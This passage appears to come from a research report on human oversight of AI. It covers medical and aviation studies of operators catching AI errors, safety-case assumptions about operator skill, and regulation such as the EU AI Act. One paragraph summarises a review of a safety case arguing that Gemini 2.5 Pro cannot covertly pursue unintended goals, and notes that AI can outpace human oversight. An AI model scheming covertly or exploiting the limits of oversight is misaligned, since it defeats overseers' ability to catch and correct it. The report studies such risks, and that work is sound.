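AI can also help beginners learn a skill, as He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool and tutor?*. They ran two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital, who learned to judge from CT scans whether a growth in the lung was cancerous. In the first, 336 trainees heard a lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half the trainees, the workshop included an AI's outline of each growth, a list of the growth's features and the estimated probability of cancer. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans with or without the AI, which was right on 25 of them. The table shows how often the trainees were right.

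| | Diagnosed without AI | Diagnosed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Training with AI improved the trainees' unaided accuracy by about three percentage points and their accuracy with AI by about six. But it did not help them catch more of the AI's errors. People trained with AI caught 65.5% of the errors, compared with 66.7% for people trained without it. The gain in accuracy with AI came entirely from a lower harmful override rate, which was 15.5% for people trained with AI and 22.8% for people trained without it.

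He and colleagues also report that AI-trained people were better at rejecting wrong advice under a stricter definition, in which the AI counts as calling a growth cancerous only if it gives a probability of at least 95%. This is weak evidence. If the AI gives a cancer a 90% probability, it counts as wrong, and a trainee who calls the growth cancerous counts as having rejected its advice, even though the trainee probably followed it.

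Average accuracy also did not reflect a dangerous change in the errors trainees made. Those who had AI only while diagnosing raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but their cancer detection rate was about eight percentage points lower. Those who had AI in both phases detected about as many cancers as those who never had it.

In the second experiment, one group diagnosed 15 scans with AI and then 15 without it. They diagnosed 87.7% of the unaided scans correctly, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had AI. Brief practice with AI therefore left these beginners more skilled, whereas it seemed to leave Liu's participants less skilled.

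The researchers think the trainees learned from the example they got by seeing each scan alongside the AI's estimate. A programmer, by contrast, can paste in an AI's code without reading it. The trainees also had more reason to pay attention, because the best performers won a cash prize. Neither experiment followed people for long, and both tested beginners, so they do not show whether experts keep their skills.

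Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, likewise report that doctors who trained with detection software performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study included only six endoscopists.

### Paying people to be accurate

If people follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort, paying them for accuracy might help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

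The last experiment showed the AI's wrong answers automatically, so its results give a catch rate directly.

| | Answered correctly | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 27% | 35% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27% | 39% |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 7% | 1% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 14% | 7% |

Paying people for accuracy doubled the catch rate, but they still got only about half as many answers right as people without AI. They also remained far less willing to say they didn't know. In a workplace, this could be as harmful as the wrong answers, because a doctor who admits to being unsure can ask a colleague. In another of the experiments, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when they were not paid for accuracy.

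Shaw and Nave call this tendency "cognitive surrender". Their reasoning experiments also showed that wrong answers from an AI lower people's accuracy. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people in those experiments became more confident even when the AI's answers misled them, and incentives did not eliminate the problem.

Other attempts to pay for accuracy have had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus neither made AI-assisted raters significantly more accurate nor reduced their overreliance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an image-classification experiment with 180 participants. A dynamic payment scheme reduced overreliance and improved the team's results, while a static one encouraged strategic behavior that defeated its purpose. The results therefore seem to depend a good deal on how the payment scheme is designed.

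Answering film trivia for ten-cent rewards is also very different from working in a hospital, where people already have strong reasons to be right. A bonus can encourage people to use their knowledge but can't add to it. Early-stage radiology residents who gave wrong scores to many malignant cases, even with sound AI estimates, needed teaching more than motivation.

### Practice with failures, warnings and answering first

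Training can also let operators see the AI fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), where 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

This is more promising than a general warning, but operators who check more do not necessarily catch more errors. Even when they look at the right gauge, they must understand what the reading means, and 24 people are too few to show how much such training would raise the catch rate. The benefit may also be short-lived with modern AI, because a new version of a model can fail in different ways from the one people trained with.

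General warnings do not seem to be enough. Wrong advice still misled Skitka's students, who knew their aid could fail, and the Pakistani doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

Explanations can backfire with people who know too little to check them, as they did with Xu's lay participants when the AI was wrong about a skin condition. Explanations added to help beginners may therefore make them more vulnerable to the AI's errors.

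Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has a better record, although it seemed to help the physicians in Xu's study more than the Swedish doctors who diagnosed ear infections. It also keeps people practising the task. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI help interferes more with learning when it arrives before people have tried to understand a problem. However, a radiologist who must read every scan unaided before seeing the AI's answer will lose much of the time the AI might have saved.

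### Different signals for experts and novices

Software can also point out that a decision matters without recommending an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that tested this with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to professionals. In some games, an AI told players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. They also played some games without help.

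Telling players which move to make and telling them only that a moment was critical both improved their results. Telling them the move helped more at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One player admitted to having become lazy and trusting the AI without calculating. Players who were told only that a moment was critical thought harder about it and also played better afterwards.

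Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the alert alone. Novices got less from it and often needed to know the move. An interface that shows only the alert, to keep experts thinking, may therefore give novices too little help.

The colonoscopy software also directs attention, by drawing a box around a possible polyp, yet in Norway it helped inexperienced endoscopists and not experienced ones. The difference may be due to what makes each task hard. A beginner can often recognise a polyp once it is boxed, but still has to find the right move after being told that a chess position is critical. Designers need to know which step their operators cannot do alone, not just whether they are novices.

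An alert without a recommendation also gives people no wrong answer to copy. But they may relax when no alert appears, as the NHS breast screening readers seemed to do when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The chess AI was highly accurate, so the experiment does not show how players would have coped with false or missing alerts.

### How long a measurement of skill lasts

None of these studies tracked the same operators' catch rate through months of AI use, so they cannot show how long a test result remains valid. If AI did cause the drop in detection in the Polish study, measurements made before the software was introduced were out of date within three months, even for doctors who had performed thousands of colonoscopies. Until there is better evidence, it would be unwise to rely on measurements taken before operators began using AI routinely.

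A beginner's score may become a poor guide to their current ability sooner. In He's study, trainees improved noticeably after diagnosing just 15 scans with AI, while participants in Liu's study did worse after a few minutes of copying answers.

It is also unclear whether unaided skill and the catch rate decline together. A doctor who finds fewer polyps without AI might still recognise most of the software's false alarms, but miss more of the polyps it fails to mark. Researchers do not know whether a decline continues, levels off or reverses with practice. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Regular work without AI is an obvious thing to try, but researchers would have to test how much a specialist needs.

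## What do existing safety rules assume about the operator?

Regulators approve an aircraft or a medical device before they know who will use it, so the safety argument has to describe the user, for example as "a trained pilot", "a licensed clinician" or "someone with the necessary competence". Someone writing a safety case for an AI system faces the same problem, and some of the assumptions behind the existing rules turned out to be wrong.

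### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. Either of two sensors could activate it, so one faulty sensor could make MCAS lower the nose when it shouldn't.

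This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined how Boeing had assessed this risk. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) shows that Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. It had assumed that:

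- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. They also affected how safe MCAS had to be. Partly because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

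Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the warnings that a faulty sensor also sets off. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once, while the test pilots had only one to diagnose.

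A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor that moved the tail surface. When he switched it on again, the problem returned, so he switched it off and left it off, and the crew landed safely. On the next flight, the pilots countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

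By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did switch it off. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crew appear to have known the procedure, but the aircraft still crashed.

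None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It did not compare the crews' experience, so the accidents provide little evidence about whether more experienced pilots would have done better. They do show that an assumption about an operator's skill is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions, because a pilot who can handle one fault in a simulator may not recognise it among several alarms.

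After the first crash, Boeing developed a software update with more layers of protection and began revising its procedures and training. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, also wanted the FAA to change how it certifies aircraft. The board's seven recommendations included reassessing other aircraft whose manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, developing methods to validate such assumptions, and revising the rules to require those methods.

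A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. Testing only the best pilots cannot validate an assumption about ordinary ones. The same applies when an AI developer measures how often its own specialists catch the system's errors, then sells the system to hospitals where residents will use it.

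### Multiplying an error rate for inexperience

The nuclear industry tries to quantify human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human reliability assessment as a set of techniques for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes in a specific task and setting. Two of these techniques, HEART and SPAR-H, start with a basic error probability for a type of task and multiply it to account for conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as time pressure or inexperience.

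In HEART, the analyst also judges how fully a condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If *m* is the multiplier at full strength and *p* is the analyst's judgement, the calculation is:

adjusted probability = basic probability × [(m − 1) × p + 1]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained operator misses a certain fault 1% of the time and that complete inexperience triples this. A new operator, for whom *p* is 1, will miss the fault 3% of the time. For someone halfway through training, *p* might be 0.5. The multiplier is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2, so this person will miss it 2% of the time. If time pressure multiplies the probability by another 5, the new operator will miss the fault 15% of the time and the half-trained one 10%.

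A similar method would be convenient for AI because a hospital could measure how often specialists miss the AI's errors and multiply that rate to estimate how often residents would. Three of the medical experiments described earlier show what the multiplier for inexperience would have been.

| Task | AI errors missed by the least experienced | AI errors missed by the most experienced | Implied multiplier |
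|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing eardrum photographs | 83% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Rating mammograms | 80.2% | 54.5% | 1.5 |
| Managing written breast-imaging cases | 54.7% | 10.7% | 5.1 |

The multiplier was almost four times as large for the written cases as for the eardrum photographs. Some of the difference may come from how each study defined experience, but a hospital would have the same difficulty choosing a definition. An analyst who applied a multiplier from one of these tasks to another could be badly wrong.

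Multiplying error rates also works poorly when errors are common. The very experienced mammography readers missed 54.5% of the AI's errors, and tripling that gives an impossible 163.5%. A trained operator in a well-run plant may seldom make a particular mistake, so the rate can be multiplied and still stay below 100%. But operators in many AI experiments, including experts, missed a large share of the AI's errors.

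A single multiplier for inexperience would also combine effects that can point in opposite directions. Domain expertise seems to help people catch an AI's errors, but practice with a tool may not, judging by Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. The multiplier would cover only missed errors, so the analyst would need a second multiplier for harmful overrides.

Xiao and colleagues report that good data are scarce even in the industries that developed these methods, and that analysts still rely on expert judgement. Data are likely to be scarcer for AI, because a developer can replace a model within months, and the new model may make errors that are easier or harder to notice. HEART and SPAR-H still offer a useful list of conditions to ask about, but a safety case for AI that used their numbers would look more precise than it was.

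### Testing a device with its intended users

Medical device manufacturers can avoid some of this guesswork by testing a device with the kind of people who will use it. IEC 62366, the international standard on medical device usability, calls for a manufacturer to write a profile of the intended users and test the device with people who match that profile. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its human factors guidance for medical devices.

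If a company designs an infusion pump for hospital nurses and tests it with nurses, those tests are no longer good evidence that the pump is safe once hospitals start sending it home with patients, because the operators have changed. Manufacturers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse silencing an alarm without reading it because it sounds too often.

The developer of IDx-DR deliberately tested it with inexperienced operators. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. When the FDA authorised the system, the University of Iowa Research Park (2018) announced that health care providers who are not normally involved in eye care could use it.

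In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. Existing staff at each practice operated the system, and they had to attest that they had never photographed eyes for medical purposes. They received four hours of training before the trial and none during it.

The staff took two photographs of each eye, and the software showed within seconds whether they were good enough. If they weren't, it showed whether the problem was the area covered or the image quality. After three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops. Here the AI checks the operator's work, the reverse of a radiologist reviewing an AI's rating.

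Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialist readers graded the images. The researchers compared the AI's results with these grades for the 819 patients who had both.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom the AI detected) | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it whom the AI cleared) | 90.7% | 82.5% |

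The system also gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the specialists could grade. This is strong evidence because the operators, patients and clinics resembled those the system was meant for. The study tested whether primary care staff could take usable photographs instead of assuming they could.

The trial does not show whether skilled operators would have achieved better results. An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about 10 percentage points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arose because the trial's operators, who had four hours' training, took poorer photographs than the experienced photographers whose images were used for the reference standard. But those photographers also captured more than twice as much of the retina, so the readers could find disease outside the AI's view. The laboratory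 patients may also have been less representative. Since no skilled photographer operated the AI, the researchers could not separate these causes.

The safety argument for IDx-DR assumes that an AI that detects 87% of cases is good enough by itself. The AI missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease, and the argument does not depend on staff noticing such misses. That standard seems reasonable when the alternative is often no eye examination at all. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, and in earlier studies that the researchers cite, ophthalmologists detected only 33% to 73% of cases.

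But the argument covers only this disease. Eleven patients had a feature that can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result because the system was not designed to look for it. An eye specialist might have noticed the feature. A clinic that uses the system still has to make sure neither staff nor patients mistake a negative result for a full eye examination.

The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To protect the results, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and withheld the images and results from the company until the trial ended.

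### Clinicians who review the AI's reasons

Other medical software leaves the decision to a clinician, and in the United States this can exempt it from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

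A program that reads a patient's record and lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines can qualify, but mammography software and IDx-DR cannot because they analyse images. The FDA recommends that the developer of such a program explain in plain language who should use it, what information it needs, and how the developer built and tested it. The program should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing.

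The FDA assumes that clinicians cannot properly review the software's reasons in an emergency. It says that urgency worsens automation bias, and it excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. Software that estimates someone's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke may therefore be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is not. According to the National Law Review, the guidance's discussion of independent review did not specifically mention time pressure or the level of automation before 2026.

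The guidance is much less specific about skill. It defines a health professional as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide health care, including physicians, nurses, respiratory therapists and technologists. Its examples describe users who are "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. A specialist and a newly licensed doctor could both fit that description, although one might catch twice as many of the software's errors as the other.

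Developers generally do not have to show that clinicians can review the recommendations successfully. The FDA says only that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". Its guidance is also not binding, so they may use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

Showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation could even lower their catch rate. In the trial of language model advice described earlier, physicians were much more likely to accept wrong advice when a citation appeared to support it. Many seem to have trusted the advice because it had a citation, without checking the citation. But a clinician who reads the cited guideline can discover an error that they couldn't find from the recommendation alone. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the clinician's knowledge and available time, and a developer could find out by including wrong recommendations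 in a usability test.

The safety of exempt software may depend heavily on the clinician's skill, but the FDA does not review whether the clinicians who actually use it are skilled enough. The exemption is therefore not evidence that a hospital's staff will catch the software's mistakes.

### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on organisations that use AI as well as on those that develop it. Its main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings, and some that are part of regulated products.

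Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's amended text, the provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
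- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The design must account for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, separately requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

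Authority and support matter because skill is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. An analyst may recognise that a risk score is wrong but follow it anyway if overriding it takes an hour of paperwork. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but other workers might give up.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. As with a person and an AI, the second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes, such as being fooled by the same lookalikes.

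Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Work on the European standards is continuing, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

| Duty | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
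| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 (amended July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in the Act, such as education | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many people could therefore oversee older systems for years before the competence duty applies.

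The amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on small companies. The change may have little effect on how well staff catch errors, since wrong advice still misled the Pakistani doctors who had taken an AI literacy course.

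The duty to appoint competent overseers could do more for safety, but the law does not define competence or require anyone to test it. Article 26 sets no minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch and no limit on harmful overrides. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment missed more than half of the AI's errors, yet a hospital might reasonably consider a radiologist with 15 years' experience competent to oversee mammography software.

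Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where the provider has much less control. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the bias directly. Awareness did not stop Skitka's students from following wrong recommendations.

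Enforcement would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that to prove an overseer relied too much on the AI, a court may need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and that for many decisions nobody knows this. Asylum claims, for example, have no known correct answer to check against. Testing overseers on cases with known answers would avoid part of this problem, but it would not prove what happened in a particular decision.

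Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Under the 2026 amendments, the guidelines that the Commission must issue on high-risk systems now have to cover Article 26, so the Commission could use them to explain how a deployer should check that its overseers are competent. Without such guidance, deployers may rely on job titles and training certificates, which are easy to document but reveal little about how many of an AI's errors a person will catch.

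## Should a safety case assume a particular level of skill?

Suppose a hospital plans to use software that reads emergency scans, and its safety case relies on doctors to catch some of the software's errors. Whoever writes the safety case must estimate how many errors the doctors will catch, which depends on how skilled they are. The writer could assume that every user is well qualified and require the hospital to bar anyone who isn't, plan for the least skilled person who might plausibly use the software, measure how well the hospital's own doctors catch errors, or assume the doctors will catch none and rely on other safeguards.

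This choice determines how accurate the software must be. Suppose the hospital will tolerate 40 uncaught AI errors in every 1,000 scans, and its doctors catch errors at the rates Dratsch's team found in mammography readers, 45.5% for very experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. If very experienced doctors read 70% of the scans and inexperienced doctors read the other 30%, the average catch rate is:

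0.7 × 45.5% + 0.3 × 19.8% = 37.8%

Dividing the 4% limit by the share of errors that doctors miss gives the highest AI error rate the hospital can accept.

| Assumption about the doctors | Catch rate | Highest acceptable AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All very experienced | 45.5% | 7.3% |
| Average of the actual workforce | 37.8% | 6.4% |
| All inexperienced | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| No credit for catching errors | 0% | 4.0% |

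Software that is wrong on 6% of scans would pass if the author assumed very experienced doctors or used the average, but would fail if the author assumed beginners or gave the doctors no credit.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a template that covers the people and organisation around an AI as well as the technology. The template has a place for claims about staffing levels, overreliance and under-reliance, but whoever writes each safety case has to supply the details, including how skilled the operators are.

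### Restricting use to qualified people

Many organisations already choose their operators by expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that they usually give oversight to experts in the task or to people trained to detect AI failures, because the work requires expert judgement. The security operations centre that let only experienced analysts use its AI assistant followed this approach, and the EU's AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems. A hospital can enforce such a rule by restricting who can log in to the software. Medical evidence also supports choosing operators by expertise, since the most experienced clinicians in several studies caught about twice as many AI errors as the least experienced.

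The main weakness is that a qualified operator won't necessarily catch most errors. The very experienced mammography readers still missed more than half of the AI's errors, and Boeing's assumptions about trained pilots proved wrong on the 737 MAX.

People also break access rules when they are busy. If the only qualified radiologist is occupied at 3 a.m., a junior doctor may borrow a colleague's login. Habli and colleagues describe something similar in intensive care. The written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start, and the doctor then writes the prescription later. Safety researchers call the procedure "work-as-imagined" and what people do "work-as-done". A safety case that describes only the procedure will be wrong about some patients, though software that enforced the procedure without exceptions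 could delay an urgent drug.

### Planning for the least skilled user

A safety case that holds for the least skilled plausible user doesn't depend on who is on duty, so it remains valid if the most skilled staff leave. The developer of IDx-DR took this approach when it tested its eye-screening system with staff who had never photographed eyes for medical purposes.

This approach may make patients wait longer for a useful tool. In the example above, the hospital would have to reject software with a 6% error rate even if it could ensure that only very experienced doctors used it. Whoever writes the safety case also has to decide who counts as a plausible user. A medical student might open the software, but so might a receptionist, who couldn't safely use any scan-reading tool that relied on its operator to catch errors.

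Anthropic's planted-error test suggests that practised users may be worse than new ones at checking permission prompts. Planning for the worst case therefore means finding the group with the lowest catch rate or the highest harmful override rate, which may not be the least experienced group.

Designing for beginners can also make a tool worse for experts. In the chess experiment, an alert was often sufficient for experts but not for novices.

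### Measuring the actual workforce

Measuring operators' skill avoids having to assume that they are experts, which is too optimistic, or beginners, which is too pessimistic. Habli and colleagues don't recommend a particular measure, but their emphasis on work-as-done supports finding out what staff actually do. Green (2022), who criticizes rules that require human oversight of government algorithms, would require agencies to support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

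The author's choice of figure from the measurements matters. Suppose the hospital's software is wrong on 5% of scans, both by day and at night. If it reads 700 scans by day and 300 at night, it makes 35 errors by day and 15 at night. The hospital could staff every shift with the same mix of 70% very experienced doctors and 30% beginners, or it could have the very experienced doctors work days and the beginners work nights.

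| Rota | AI errors caught by day (of 35) | AI errors caught at night (of 15) | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix on every shift | 13.2 | 5.7 | 37.8% |
| Only beginners at night | 15.9 | 3.0 | 37.8% |

Both rotas have the same average catch rate. But if beginners work nights alone, 12 of the 15 night-time errors get through, compared with about nine on mixed shifts. The night shift then catches 19.8% of errors, roughly half the rate the safety case would report.

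The difference would matter more if the software also made more errors at night, perhaps because badly injured patients find it harder to lie still. If its error rate doubled to 10% at night, it would make 30 errors on the night scans, and the beginners would miss about 24 of them. The very experienced doctors would miss about 19 errors during the day, so night scans would account for more than half of the missed errors despite being only 30% of all scans.

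The average still helps predict how many errors the hospital will miss in a year. But to protect patients who arrive at night, the safety case needs a minimum catch rate for every shift and evidence that the weakest shift meets it. If the night shift falls short, the hospital can, for example, move some experienced doctors from days to nights. This might cost more, and the day shift would catch fewer errors.

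If a hospital hasn't measured its own staff, a catch rate from a published study may not be a safe substitute. One reason is that the study's team may have worked differently. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sort 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types, using features such as roles, leadership and communication, and question whether findings from one type apply to another. For example, a catch rate from doctors who each judged one suggestion alone may not apply to a team that discusses cases.

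### Giving the operator no credit

A safety case can also avoid relying on people to catch errors. The AI then has to be safe enough by itself or with technical safeguards. Habli and colleagues describe a monitor that checks the output of an AI stabilising a drone and blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction. Another kind of monitor switches to a simpler conventional system when the AI performs badly. Anthropic moved in this direction when it replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default in its coding agent.

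*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that people can provide much protection. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Part of that argument was that ordinary oversight prevents employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it. The reviewers object that AI systems can act faster than employees, make the same mistake in many places and produce more output than people can realistically check.

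They also point out that ordinary oversight sometimes fails with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. These errors got through without anyone having to hide them. But the accidents don't show what share of dangerous changes reviewers miss, because the changes they stop rarely make the news.

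Technical safeguards have limits too. A monitor can recognise a violent turn by a drone, but when software reads a scan, there is no correct answer available at the time to check its output against. And a safety case that gives doctors no credit ignores real protection if they do catch errors. In the example, the hospital would have to reject software with a 5% error rate, although even its beginners would catch enough errors to keep it within the limit.

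Operators can also do harm by replacing correct results with wrong ones. A safety case therefore has to either count these harmful overrides, even if it gives operators no credit for catching errors, or restrict them, for instance by requiring a second opinion before a doctor rejects the software's result.

### Checks that mainly shift blame

Some critics argue that organisations appoint a human checker mainly so that someone else is responsible when the AI fails. Green writes that policies requiring human oversight give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. Yet US policymakers increasingly choose to keep a "human in the loop" as the safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

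The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system, much as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take, and a nurse who is blamed for not catching the mistake.

Something like this may have happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Brand (2026), in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*, reports that the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Brand asks whether Uber's engineers and managers, or the officials who allowed the tests, were also responsible.

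In medicine, the law can encourage the same result. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain that in England and Wales it is easier for a patient to sue a doctor for negligence than to prove that software was defective. The hospital usually pays, but only if the patient shows that the doctor was at fault. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, declared a competing interest as someone who could bear this liability.

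Human checks do sometimes work. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County recognised many of their software's miscalculated scores. But a check depends on the operator having a realistic chance of catching the error. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact, when even an excellent driver could have done little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

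A measured catch rate makes it harder for a hospital to blame individual doctors unfairly. If the hospital knows that its night shift catches 20% of the software's errors, it knows that the other 80% will get through. It accepted that risk when it chose the software and the rota, so it can't reasonably treat each missed error as a surprising lapse by one doctor. If the safety case only assumes "a competent clinician", the hospital can say after an error that the clinician wasn't competent.

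Another response is to change what the AI tells people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reports a proposal that, until lawmakers reform product liability, health services should use only tools that present information without recommending a decision. Lawton's team suggests that software could predict how each treatment would affect a diabetes patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient could then choose together. This would give the doctor a more meaningful role, but a wrong prediction could still mislead them.

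### People without access to experts

Habli and colleagues cite the OECD's view that AI could bring health services to people who live hours from the nearest clinic or hospital. A rule that only specialists may use a tool would deny it to many of these people. A rule that the tool must be safe with beginners, or without any help from its operator, might keep it from everyone until the AI improves. Requiring every clinic to measure its staff's skill could exclude small ones that can't afford the work. Safety analysis can be expensive. Barrett's team spent about four person-months just reviewing one published safety case.

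Whether a tool is acceptable should therefore depend partly on what care patients would get without it. In the Turkish study of chest X-rays, restricting the tool to specialists would have denied general practitioners useful alerts. But the AI in that study was always right, so the benefit would be smaller with a tool that made mistakes.

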